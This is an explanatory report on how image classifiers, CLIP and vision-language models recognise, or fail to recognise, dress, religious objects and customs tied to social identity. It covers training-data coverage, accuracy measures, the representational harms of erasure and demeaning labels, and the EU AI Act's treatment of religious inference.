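# How Well Image Recognition Systems Handle Dress, Religious Objects and Customs Tied to Social Identity

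## How recognition systems learn what things are called

Image recognition systems are computer programs that name what a photograph shows. Search engines use them to find pictures, and photo apps use them to sort albums. They also describe images for people who cannot see them. Studies of their fairness usually compare how well they work on different groups of people. A smaller body of research examines identity-linked items, which are garments, religious objects, assistive devices, ceremonies and other practices that form part of a group's identity. Researchers want to know how often these items appear in training data, whether systems recognise them, and whether their scarcity in the data explains the failures.

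An image recognition system can fail to identify a Hanukkah menorah, the nine-branched lamp that Jewish households light over the eight nights of the festival, for at least four reasons. Its developers may never have put "menorah" on the list of names it can give. The name may be on the list, but with too few example photographs for the system to learn how a menorah differs from other candelabra. There may be many examples that look unlike the menorah in the photograph, such as hundreds of silver lamps with curved arms when the user's menorah is a row of clay oil cups. Or the training pictures may include plenty of menorahs captioned only "candles". The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, but more photographs will not help if the name is missing from the list, nor will adding the name if the captions never use it.

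### Three kinds of system

The evidence concerns three kinds of recognition system. The oldest is the classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels. Developers write the list, collect photographs for each label, and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. For a new photograph, the classifier computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score, so it cannot return a name that isn't on the list.

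The best-known list comes from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the list's 1,000 categories. They started from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, drew categories at random from those that already had pictures, and removed by hand the ones that seemed too obscure. Later they dropped categories that were hard to locate in a picture and replaced 90 others with dog breeds. The list has not changed since 2012. It appears in full in the *Dataset Card for ImageNet* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. It includes "candle", "altar", "church", "mosque", "prayer rug", "vestment", "kimono", "abaya" and "Christmas stocking", but not "menorah", "synagogue" or "sari". "Candle" is about the best label a classifier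 using this list can give the photograph above.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, works without a fixed list of names. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes its two parts, which were trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a long row of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Training uses batches of 32,768 pictures with their captions, and adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of a picture and its own caption move closer together while those of mismatched pairs move apart. The user then supplies the candidate names, in any words they like. They can always include "menorah", but whether it helps depends on how the word was used in the training captions.

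Current vision-language models, the kind inside chat assistants, answer in free text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) describes one such design. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, a small network called a merger compresses them and converts them into the language model's input format, and the language model writes an answer based on the picture and the user's question. The image encoder comes from SigLIP 2, a model of the same family as CLIP, so the older matching approach is still part of the design. If the encoder's output does not distinguish a menorah from other candelabra, the language model can rely only on context, such as Hebrew lettering on a box of candles.

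Free text is harder to score than a label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to score it. In the open-world set-up, the model describes the picture freely, and a text encoder matches the description to the nearest name on the researchers' list. In multiple choice, the model picks from a few options, usually four. In the closed-world set-up, the question includes every name on the list, and the model is asked to pick exactly one.

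Each of these tests can give misleading results. "Menorah" is easy to choose over "bicycle", "teapot" and "goose", but much harder to choose over "candelabrum", "candle" and "table lamp". In a closed-world test with strict matching, a model that answers "hanukkiah", the usual modern Hebrew name for the lamp, gets no credit if the list has only "menorah". Kisel and colleagues propose mapping answers outside the list to the nearest listed name, which allows some of them to be counted as correct.

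### Zero-shot classification, worked through

Zero-shot classification means using CLIP to choose among names without giving it any example pictures for the task. For instance, CLIP might have to choose among "costume", "sari" and "curtain" for a photograph of a wedding guest in a silk sari. If it is given a handful of example pictures for each name, the task is called few-shot classification.

The researcher first puts each name into a sentence, since captions on the web are rarely single words. Radford and colleagues use "A photo of a {label}." as their default. The text encoder turns the three sentences into three embeddings and the image encoder turns the photograph into a fourth. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between the photograph's embedding and each of the others. For two embeddings a and b this is

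cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1, and is higher the more nearly the two point in the same direction.

The program then multiplies each similarity by a scaling factor that it learned in training, which CLIP's developers capped at 100. Finally a function called softmax converts the results into percentages: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. With invented similarities, and the factor at its cap, the sum looks like this:

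| Name | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| costume | 0.27 | 27 | 73.0% |
| sari | 0.26 | 26 | 26.8% |
| curtain | 0.21 | 21 | 0.2% |

The system outputs the label "costume". It converts a similarity difference of 0.01 into probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, and a test that records only the top label counts the result simply as an error.

The percentages also depend on which names are on the list. If "costume" is removed and nothing else changes, "sari" gets 99.3%. If only "sari" is removed, "costume" gets 99.8%, which looks like near certainty about a wrong answer. Softmax makes the percentages add up to 100% whether or not the right name is on the list, so a high percentage means only that a name scored higher than the others.

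Wording also matters because a label can have more than one meaning. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" could mean an athlete as easily as a dog, and they added "a type of pet" to the sentence for a test on pets. "Menorah" is ambiguous too, though less so, because it also names the seven-branched lamp of the ancient Temple in Jerusalem.

Captions in the training data may be one reason a system ranks "costume" above "sari". If many web pages described photographs of saris as "traditional costume", training would have led the system to associate those pictures with that phrase.

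### Where the pictures come from

ImageNet drew its pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and from image search engines. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the builders searched for each category's WordNet synonyms, then for translations into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at each result beside a definition of the category and voted on whether the object was there. A picture needed a convincing majority to stay. The pictures in a category therefore depend on what people upload, what a search engine returns for a given word in a given language, and what the workers agree to call by that name. For example, a worker who has seen only silver menorahs may well vote against a picture of a clay one.

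Models that learn from captions need far more pictures than people can check by hand, so their developers collect pictures from web pages along with nearby text. Much of that text is alt text, a short description that a page's author can attach to an image for screen readers, which read pages aloud. Many authors leave it out. CLIP's developers collected 400 million image-text pairs by looking for text that contained any of 500,000 search terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. They started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added common two-word phrases, the titles of frequently searched articles and any WordNet entries not already on the list. A garment whose name seldom appears in English Wikipedia was therefore less likely to have its own search term.

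Google's ALIGN, a model much like CLIP, used simpler rules to select its training data. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) filtered images with English alt text down to 1.8 billion image-text pairs. They dropped any text that was shorter than three words or longer than twenty, contained a rare word, or appeared with more than ten images. The length rule excludes pictures with the alt text "menorah" or "Hanukkah menorah" but allows one with "Candles on a windowsill".

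More recent developers let models do some of the sorting and rewriting. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a pipeline that keeps a web caption when a CLIP model scores it as a close match for its image. Other models write new captions for low-scoring images. This process risks removing the names of unusual objects. If the scoring model only weakly associates images of menorahs with the word "menorah", a correct caption gets a low score, and its replacement may read "lit candles".

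The Qwen team also rewrites captions, but its captioning model uses the original text as well as the image, so a specific name has some chance of being kept. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the source material is mostly Chinese and English. The team adds pictures to sparse regions of its image collection, but in a separate collection of named entities it samples prominent entities more heavily than rare ones. These two policies have opposite effects on how often a rarely photographed ceremonial object appears in the training data.

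Research teams can also commission pictures. They write a list of objects, choose places, and pay photographers or local residents to take the photographs. This method reaches homes that Flickr does not, and the team knows where each picture comes from. But it is slow and expensive, so the collections are small, and an object such as a menorah appears in them only if the team asked for it or it happened to be in the room. Photographers also need permission to attend a ceremony, and some communities will not give it.

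### Accuracy, top-5 accuracy and gaps

Accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system labels correctly. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts a picture as correct if the right label is among the system's five highest-scoring labels. The ImageNet organisers adopted it because each of their pictures had only one official label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a system that named the apple first would not really be wrong. For identity-linked items, top-5 accuracy can hide mistakes. If a system's top five labels for a picture of a menorah are "candle", "table lamp", "torch", "altar" and "menorah", in that order, it passes the top-5 test, but an app that displays only the first label will show "candle".

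A gap is the difference between two accuracies, measured in percentage points. If a system recognises 90% of Christmas stockings and 60% of menorahs, the gap is 30 percentage points. In relative terms, its accuracy on menorahs is a third lower and its error rate is four times as high (40% against 10%). These figures all describe the same result, so it helps to check which one a study uses.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system recognises any single item. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for most comparisons, has 50,000 pictures, 50 for each category. A system that fails on every picture in one category loses only a tenth of a percentage point. Each picture counts for two percentage points of its category's own accuracy, so small gaps between single categories may be noise. Items that are not among the categories, such as the menorah, do not affect the overall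 figure at all. They therefore played no part in the results of the ImageNet classification contest, which the organisers retired after the winning top-5 error had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

### Coverage, label vocabulary and under-performance

Coverage is how many usable examples of an item a dataset holds, judged against a stated threshold or reference distribution. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives payot (the sidelocks that some Orthodox Jewish men wear), the Torah and the lighting of a menorah as examples of what one might count this way. Label vocabulary is the set of names a dataset or system can apply. Under-performance is lower accuracy on one set of items or images than on a comparable set. Researchers measure coverage by inspecting the data, vocabulary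 by reading the list of names, and under-performance by running the system.

Whether a dataset contains pictures of an object, whether it has a label for that object, and whether a system trained on it recognizes the object cannot safely be inferred from one another. A dataset can contain thousands of pictures of menorahs, all labeled "candle". A label can also exist with hardly any pictures behind it. WordNet has more than 100,000 entries, and ImageNet had pictures for 21,841 of them by 2014. Even with many labeled pictures, a system may misidentify an object because the test photographs look different from the training ones or because a competing label such as "costume" is too similar. With few pictures, it may still succeed if the object is distinctive. A system might learn a menorah's row of nine branches from a few dozen examples but need thousands to tell two similar weaves apart. Katzman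 and colleagues describe the link between scarcity and failure as a premise of the studies that count items, and that premise still has to be tested.

Recognising identity-linked items is a different problem from the more familiar one of recognising the faces of different groups equally well. Face studies typically apply the same labels to everyone. A system classifies faces of different skin tones as "man" or "woman", and researchers compare the error rates. With identity-linked items, the system may not have the label at all, and often there is no person in the picture. A system that cannot name a menorah in a shop window leaves out part of Jewish life, even if the menorah belongs to no one in particular. Katzman and colleagues therefore count such failures as erasure, a harm to the group.

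A system that does well at recognizing people may do badly at naming their clothes, and vice versa. For example, a system can label every woman in a set of wedding photographs "person" and call each sari a costume. But the two tasks can also affect each other. When a system does not apply "person" to someone in a hijab, the hijab may be causing the error, and average accuracy across faces would not reveal this.

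## Why failing to name an item can harm the group it belongs to

Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, observes that most research on fairness in machine learning implicitly appeals to an equal distribution of goods such as opportunities. A program that screens job applicants, for example, may reject qualified members of one group more often than those of another. A photo app that labels a menorah "candle" doesn't deny anyone a job or loan, so any harm the label does must be of another kind.

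Failing to name an item can cause what Katzman and colleagues call representational harm. The term covers output that affects what people believe about a social group and, through those beliefs, the group's standing in society. Allocational harm, by contrast, means that members of a group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, in areas such as employment, finance and housing. On this account, representational harm affects every member of the group.

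The argument for harm concerns image tagging, the task of attaching words to a picture to describe what matters most in it. A tagger leaves out most of what a photograph shows. People who read its tags in search results and albums, or hear them through a screen reader, may take from them a sense of what deserves mention. The argument depends on this audience. A car's obstacle detector also labels objects, but the car uses the labels to brake and nobody reads them.

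### Reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing

Katzman and colleagues identify four types of representational harm. One is reifying a group, which means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. Software that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" does this, because it treats gender as binary and visible in a person's appearance. Another is stereotyping, which means repeating an over-general belief about a group, as when a tagger applies "nurse" to photographs of female doctors.

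Demeaning a group means suggesting that it deserves less respect than others. In the best-known case, Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Tagging a religious group's wedding clothing as "costume" is also demeaning, because the word trivialises the group's traditions. Erasing a group means failing to correctly tag people as members of it, or failing to correctly tag an attribute, artifact or activity that is part of its identity.

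Two examples of erasing have different causes. In one, a system has tags for Christian objects but no "menorah" tag, so the fault lies in its label vocabulary. In the other, a system has a "person" tag but does not apply it to people in hijabs.

A missing "menorah" tag can seem like a slight to Judaism if the system can name Christian objects such as altars and Christmas stockings. It would not seem like one in a tagger for wildlife cameras, which has no reason to name religious objects. Such an imbalance can be unintentional, as it was in ImageNet, whose categories were chosen largely at random.

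A system can also erase a group by leaving out why the group matters to a scene. The labels "people", "walking" and "street" are accurate for a photograph of suffragists marching, but they omit the injustice the women were marching against.

These types of harm can overlap. A tagger that labels a wedding sari "costume" has also failed to apply "sari", which meets the definition of erasing. "Costume" is also insulting because it suggests the wearer is playing a role. The label "clothing" would avoid the insult but still leave the garment unnamed.

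### Five ways to look for erasure

Katzman and colleagues sorted earlier fairness measurements for image tagging into five approaches. The examples in the last column are theirs.

| Approach | What researchers examine | Possible evidence of erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Whether particular tags, images or pairings occur at all | The available tags include "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah" |
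| Distribution | How often tags or kinds of image occur | Foods from the Global North get their specific names, while foods from the Global South get "food" |
| Performance | How accurate the tags are for different groups or kinds of image | Objects in pictures from the Global North get correct tags more often than those from the Global South |
| Perturbation | Whether tags change when one aspect of a picture changes | "Person" disappears when researchers add an assistive device to the picture |
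| Internals | What the model computes on its way to a tag | The system ignores wheelchair users when it applies "people" to a group |

If the developer publishes its list of tags, an incidence-based check for a missing "menorah" tag takes minutes. But a reviewer who has never heard of a mezuzah, the small case holding a parchment scroll that many Jewish households fix to a doorpost, will not notice that the list has no tag for it. Katzman and colleagues think it is probably impossible to identify every problem of this sort in advance.

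Distribution-based work takes two forms. Some researchers compare the tags that a system gives to different groups' pictures, as in the food example. Others count the people in the training data, and sometimes the identity-linked items too, then compare the counts with a reference distribution. The choice of reference can decide the result. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of religious objects, 200 of them Jewish. If the reference is an equal split among ten religions, the dataset should have 1,000 pictures of Jewish objects, so it has a large coverage gap. If the reference is share of world population, of which Jews make up about 0.2%, the dataset should have 20, and it has ten times that many.

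Counting how often an item appears in training data rests on the premise that scarcity leads to failure. Katzman and colleagues write that systems may under-perform on what the training data does not represent sufficiently well. This is an empirical claim that could be false for a given item. But if "sufficiently" has no number attached, no result could count against the claim, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by calling the data insufficient. A fair test would state the threshold or expected trend beforehand, then count an item's pictures in a particular system's training data and measure that system's accuracy on the item. It would also have to allow for items that are both rare and hard to tell apart, since rarity may not be what makes them hard.

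Performance-based work is based on the value judgement that systems should work equally well for different groups. One example is testing a system on images of bridegrooms from several countries. Such tests can show that a system is less accurate for some groups, but the gap in accuracy alone does not explain why.

Perturbation gives stronger evidence of cause, because researchers change one aspect of a picture and leave the rest alone. If a system tags a woman "person" but stops doing so after researchers add a hijab to the same photograph, either the hijab or a flaw in the editing caused the change. Image-editing studies of dress and assistive devices use this design. It can also reveal insulting labels, as in Katzman and colleagues' example of a system that applies "costume" after researchers add a cheongsam, a fitted Chinese dress.

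Studies of a model's internals often use a saliency map, which highlights the regions of a picture that most affect the score for a tag. Suppose the "people" tag on a group photograph depends on everyone except a man in a wheelchair. The tag would still pass an accuracy test because it is correct, even though the man had no effect on it.

Each of the five approaches can measure more than one type of harm. A gap in accuracy between men and women on the label "doctor" may be evidence of stereotyping, while a gap between objects from different regions may be evidence of erasing. Katzman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which harm they mean to measure and to use several approaches together.

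### Measuring the harms in captions

In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and two colleagues (2022), all of whom also worked on the tagging paper, tried to measure the harms in its taxonomy. They used an earlier version that included a fifth type of harm, denying people the chance to identify themselves. Captions are free text, so there is no list to search for a missing "menorah". They also describe only the most salient parts of a picture, so an omission is not necessarily a mistake.

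The method compares four descriptions of the same picture: human labels, the vision model's labels, human captions, and the whole system's captions. Researchers treat one description as correct and check another against it, which helps locate a fault. Suppose people labelled a picture "menorah" and the system's caption is "a table with candles on it". If the vision model also produced the label "menorah", the fault lies later in the system. Either the language model dropped the word, or the human captions it learned from leave the word out. If the human captions include "menorah" too, the language model is the more likely cause.

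Labels and sentences are hard to compare directly, so Wang and colleagues used a parser to turn each caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects in a sentence, their attributes and the relations between them. "A woman lights a brass menorah" would give the objects "woman" and "menorah", the pair "menorah, brass" and the triple "woman, light, menorah". The triple is useful for items tied to social identity because, unlike a list of objects, it records an activity.

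They then matched each word to its group of synonyms in WordNet, so that "big" and "large" could count as the same description. WordNet also arranges meanings from general to specific, with "fork" under "utensil", so a researcher could use it to separate a caption that is too general ("candelabrum" for a menorah) from one that is wrong ("trophy"). The matching uses each word's most common meaning, which causes errors. It matches "controller", often a video game device, to the sense meaning an accountant, and would probably match a nun's "habit" to the sense meaning a behaviour.

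Wang and colleagues tested VinVL, which then led the captioning rankings on COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs with captions by paid workers. They used 17,360 pictures from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, whose captions come from alt text. In 65% of the COCO captions, VinVL included at least one word that appeared to be wrong because it named something not visible in the picture, was more specific than the human labels, or matched nothing in them. Wang and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on stereotyping, since many cases came from incomplete labels or quirks of WordNet, which lists "street" as a more specific word for "road".

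In a narrower test, captions correctly mentioned a tie less often when annotators had labelled the person in the picture female, even after the researchers corrected for the size and position of objects. Stereotypes may explain this, but the researchers could not be sure.

They also checked whether captions mentioned the people in a picture. The gap between people with darker and lighter skin was 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues count such omissions as demeaning, because leaving people out dehumanises them. In the tagging paper, a missing "person" tag counts as erasing, so even the researchers who distinguished the two types of harm evidently don't separate them sharply.

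Wang and colleagues put their techniques for measuring erasure in an online supplement because the techniques resemble earlier ones for tagging and object detection. The main paper gives no figures for religious or ceremonial objects. COCO would be a poor source of such figures, because its 80 standard object types include a tie but nothing religious. Wang and colleagues note that if COCO has no pictures of some scene, results on COCO can't show how a system would caption it. Comparing a system's captions with human ones can also miss failures, since a paid worker and the system might both write "candles" for a menorah.

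The method also needs adapting for newer systems. It compares the caption with the readable labels that VinVL's vision model produced, but models such as Qwen3-VL use embeddings at that stage instead of labels.

### A wider definition of erasure

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues extended the idea beyond images in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithms and adopted the tagging taxonomy's names for representational harms. They define erasure as people, attributes or artifacts associated with a group being "systematically absent or under-represented", so it can also occur in a search engine or a language model, where there may be no tags.

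The wider definition makes it harder to study whether gaps in training data lead to erasure, because it can count a shortage of menorahs in a dataset as erasure in itself. A researcher who then concludes that scarcity leads to erasure has only restated the definition. Under the tagging definition, the researcher has to run the system to find out whether the shortage has that effect. It is therefore safer to use "erasure" only for failures of recognition and to call the shortage a coverage gap.

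Shelby and colleagues also describe quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. A Jewish user who searches her own album for "menorah" and finds nothing has suffered this kind of harm, whether or not the failure also affects the standing of Jews in general. The review adds little evidence on religious objects, since the only source it cites for the erasure of under-represented religious identities is the tagging paper.

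### Whose item is it, and who suffers the harm?

The argument depends on assigning items to groups, and people can dispute those assignments. Hindu, Muslim and Christian women in South Asia all wear saris. Many Muslim women do not wear a hijab, and most Jewish men do not have payot. A list of "Jewish items" drawn from Orthodox practice would leave out much of Jewish life. Publishing such a list could itself reify the group, in Katzman and colleagues' sense, by presenting disputed boundaries as settled.

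Part of this difficulty goes away if the tag names only the object. The tag "menorah" on a photograph of a lamp does not indicate who owns it. Researchers link the object to a group when they choose which items to test and decide how to describe a failure. Wang and colleagues want people whom these systems could harm to help design the measurements. That would improve the choice of items, although members of a group may well disagree with one another.

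On Katzman and colleagues' account, a missing tag can harm Jews even if no Jewish person ever notices it, because the harm depends on how the tags affect whoever uses them. A user who is not Jewish, and whose photo app names Christian objects but never Jewish ones, may come to think that Jewish practice is marginal.

This is the weakest part of the case, because the tagging paper gives an argument and examples but does not measure whether using a tagger that lacks "menorah" changes anyone's beliefs. One missing tag probably changes very little. The claim is more plausible for a pattern of missing tags that millions of people encounter every day, but that would also need evidence.

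One could argue that the omission is wrong whatever users come to believe. Katzman and colleagues write that erasure implies that a group's members are not worthy of recognition, and an implication can be insulting even if it persuades nobody. Since software has no opinion of Judaism to express, this complaint fits the developers better, because they chose the list of names or did not check what was missing from it.

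Naming items correctly would not end stereotyping. Katzman and colleagues cite systems that tended to tag men by profession and women by appearance, and they count this as stereotyping even when every tag is right. A tagger that learned "hijab" could treat Muslim women the same way. For example, it might correctly tag one surgeon "hijab" and her bareheaded colleague "surgeon".

### Surveillance and the EU's AI Act

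A system that recognizes hijabs can also be used to find people wearing them. Katzman and colleagues acknowledge that marking people as members of a group can make them more visible, and so more vulnerable to violence, surveillance and loss of employment. Their main concern is tags for people, such as gender labels imposed without consent. But tags for objects can also mark people as members of a group if the objects indicate membership reliably enough. For example, an official with access to a city's cameras could search for Muslims without a "Muslim" tag if the "hijab" and "prayer rug" tags worked well.

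Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that sort people individually, on the basis of biometric data, to infer their religious or philosophical beliefs, race, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data includes physical features such as the face and behaviour such as gait. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a banned system that claims to deduce religion from people's faces or tattoos.

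The definition excludes clothes and accessories, and the guidelines specifically mention scarfs and crosses. The ban therefore covers a system that infers religion from a cross tattooed on someone's arm, but not one that relies only on a cross worn on a chain or one that picks out women in a station by their headscarves alone. A system that used both the face and the scarf would be harder to classify.

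The Act treats other biometric sorting by sensitive traits as high-risk, which brings extra obligations, but sorting by clothes alone is not biometric, so it falls outside that category too. Data protection and anti-discrimination law may still apply. The guidelines of 4 February 2025 are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation is up to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

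This particular ban does not stop a developer from adding "menorah" or "hijab" to a tagger. It also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which the European Commission says may be necessary to check that training data represents demographic groups equally. But an exclusion that permits harmless tagging of religious dress also permits tracking people by that dress.

### When the cure for one harm causes another

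The simplest way to prevent a wrong or insulting tag is to remove it. A system with no tags for religious dress cannot apply them to the wrong person, and it is less useful to someone who wants to track a religious minority. But it also erases the groups whose dress it can no longer name. If the tag "sari" is available, though, a system can apply it to a curtain or a fancy-dress outfit. Katzman and colleagues conclude that efforts to reduce one type of representational harm can increase another.

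Filters for offensive material can have the same effect. When the social network Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities. Making tags more uniform also has a drawback. A developer might require the same mix of tags for Black and white football players to avoid stereotypes, but the tags could then fail to reflect real differences in the groups' experiences.

A system can also avoid giving offence by writing bland captions. In Wang and colleagues' main estimate, none of VinVL's COCO captions contained words known to be demeaning, while 58 of the human captions did. COCO has five human captions for each picture, which gives people more chances to offend, but the researchers think the likely reason is that VinVL's captions were less varied. A system that writes "a person standing in a room" will rarely insult anyone, but it will also rarely mention a menorah.

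Katzman and colleagues reply that which harm to risk depends at least partly on what the system is used for. Developers of a tagger for a social media platform might remove certain tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people. Developers of alt text software for blind and low-vision users might decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes applying a wrong tag. A blind user may have to rely on the description to know that a photograph shows a menorah, which a sighted user can see even if the tag is missing or wrong.

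Specific names can also cause harm, because a blind user cannot look at the picture to catch a mistake. A system that calls every branched candlestick a "menorah" would mislead users in a way that "candlestick" would not. One compromise is to use the specific name when the system has good grounds for it and the general name when it is unsure.

The people in a picture also have an interest in how software describes them. Sarhan and Hegelich, political data scientists in Munich, point out that research on image captions has long considered accessibility but has paid less attention to the people and groups shown. A blind wedding guest may want to know that the woman beside her in a photograph wears a headscarf, while that woman may prefer that the software not mention it. A developer can limit what an app reveals by letting it recognise the scarf but mention it only when the user asks. However,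 if the developer also publishes the model, other people can use it to search images for headscarves.

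## Counting what is in the training data

To find out whether a system fails on menorahs because its training data has too few of them, a researcher first needs to know how many it has. Datasets rarely include such counts, so researchers estimate them. They check the photos' locations, the dataset's labels or the words in its captions, or they have people or software go through the images. Each method has blind spots, several of which are worst for identity-linked items.

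### How many examples are enough

The most exact definition of coverage comes from database research. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, treat a dataset as a table in which each row is an example and each column is an attribute, such as the object or the setting. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the rest open. "Menorah, any setting" is a pattern, and so is "menorah, at home". The coverage of a pattern P in a dataset D is the number of rows t that match it:

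cov(P, D) = |{t ∈ D : t matches P}|.

Someone then chooses a threshold, written τ (tau). If cov(P, D) is at least τ, the pattern is covered. If not, it is uncovered.

This example uses invented counts and a threshold of 30. A diya is a small oil lamp, often made of clay, that many Hindus light at Diwali.

| Object | At home | In a public place | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas tree | 400 | 250 | 650 |
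| Menorah | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Diya | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Any object | 421 | 309 | 730 |

Four patterns fall below the threshold: diyas in any setting, diyas at home, diyas in public and menorahs at home. Listing all four would be redundant, since a dataset with too few diyas overall must also have too few in each setting. Asudeh and colleagues therefore look for maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered patterns that become covered when any one of their fixed attributes is left open. The table has two, "diya, any setting" and "menorah, at home". Counting menorahs without separating them by setting would miss the second, because the total of 60 is twice the threshold. This gap matters because many public menorahs are electric and several metres tall, and a system that learned from them might not recognise a small brass one on a windowsill.

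The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 59,049 patterns, because each attribute can be yes, no or left unspecified. In the worst case, even the list of maximal uncovered patterns grows exponentially. Asudeh and colleagues rely on a human expert to choose the attributes that matter and discard combinations that rarely occur.

The choice of threshold is less rigorous than the rest. Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30 as a rule of thumb and cite advice to survey researchers to have 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. Their own experiment produced similar numbers, but it used criminal records. None of this shows how many photographs a network needs to tell a menorah from other candelabra. Builders of image datasets have used quite different numbers. For the first release of Open Images, a collection of about nine million Flickr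 photographs, Google counted a label as trainable if it had at least 20 training images and 50 validation images. ImageNet aimed for an average of 1,000 images per concept, according to Hugging Face. A dataset with 200 menorahs could meet the Open Images minimum but would fall far short of ImageNet's target.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a coverage gap can cause errors. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, trained a network to judge from infrared pictures whether a driver's eyes were open. They left everyone who wore glasses out of the training data. Average accuracy was 91.5% overall but 81% for people with glasses, and the gap narrowed as they added between 20 and 100 pictures of glasses-wearers to each of the two classes and retrained. Because they changed the data themselves, this is better evidence of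 cause than a correlation would be. But the network never had to name the glasses, so the result doesn't show how many examples it takes to learn the name of something people wear.

### Counting by country

Location is one of the easier things to count, because many photographs carry some record of where they come from. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used text and web-address data to identify the country for about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images. More than 32% of these came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2% from India. They could locate a smaller share of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet (the full 2011 release, not only the contest's 1,000 categories). Of the pictures they located, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China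 and 2.1% from India.

These figures are easier to interpret as representation ratios, which divide a country's share of the images by its share of the world's population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. In 2017 the United States had about 4.3% of the world's people and India about 17.8%.

| Dataset | Country | Share of located images | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
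| Open Images | United States | 32% | 4.3% | 7.4 |
| Open Images | India | 2% | 17.8% | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | United States | 45% | 4.3% | 10.5 |
| ImageNet | India | 2.1% | 17.8% | 0.12 |

Per person, then, the United States had about 66 times as many located photographs in Open Images as India did.

Nobody knows where the other 7 million photographs come from, and Shankar and colleagues accept that their sample may not be typical. But it would have to be very untypical to change the conclusion. For India to make up 17.8% of the whole dataset, about 22% of the unlocated photographs would have to be Indian, which is eleven times the rate among the located ones.

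The more serious problem is that a country is a poor proxy for a religion or an ethnic group. About 80% of Indians are Hindu and 14% are Muslim, and tens of millions are Christian or Sikh. In a country count, a photograph of a Sikh wedding in India counts the same as one of a mosque or a railway timetable there. Country counts can also make a group's coverage look worse than it is. Roughly four in ten of the world's Jews live in the United States, so Open Images, which skews American, may well have more menorahs than it would if its photographs matched the world's population. And peoples such as the Roma, who are a minority in every country where they live, have no national total of their own.

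### Who took the photographs

Photographs taken in a country may not show what its residents would choose to photograph. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) collected 18 years of Flickr search results for the names of 54 African countries and, for comparison, four European countries, each with about the same population as one of the African countries. Switzerland had 129,518 photographs with map coordinates, about 18 times as many as Sierra Leone, which had 7,303. Finland had about 41 times as many as the Central African Republic.

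Part of that difference arises because a smaller share of Sierra Leone's pictures carry coordinates. Switzerland has only about ten times as many search results as Sierra Leone when pictures without coordinates are included. In Rwanda, just 7% of pictures carry coordinates. A study that counts only photographs with coordinates can therefore exaggerate a shortage.

Naggita and colleagues then selected 2,000 photographs from each of the eight matched countries and checked where the photographers said they lived. Foreigners had taken about 2.7 times as many as locals in Sierra Leone, but 31% fewer than locals in Switzerland. The method counts an emigrant visiting home as a foreigner, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

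Paid annotators judged that about 90% of the pictures in the same sample showed public places, in both Africa and Europe. If that share applies to all the located photographs, roughly 13,000 from Switzerland were taken in private homes, compared with about 700 from Sierra Leone. Any Sierra Leonean household shrines, prayer corners or festival tables in the data would be among those 700. Even fewer would be available to a dataset such as Open Images, which takes only photographs with a Creative Commons licence, because four in five of the African search results were marked "All Rights Reserved".

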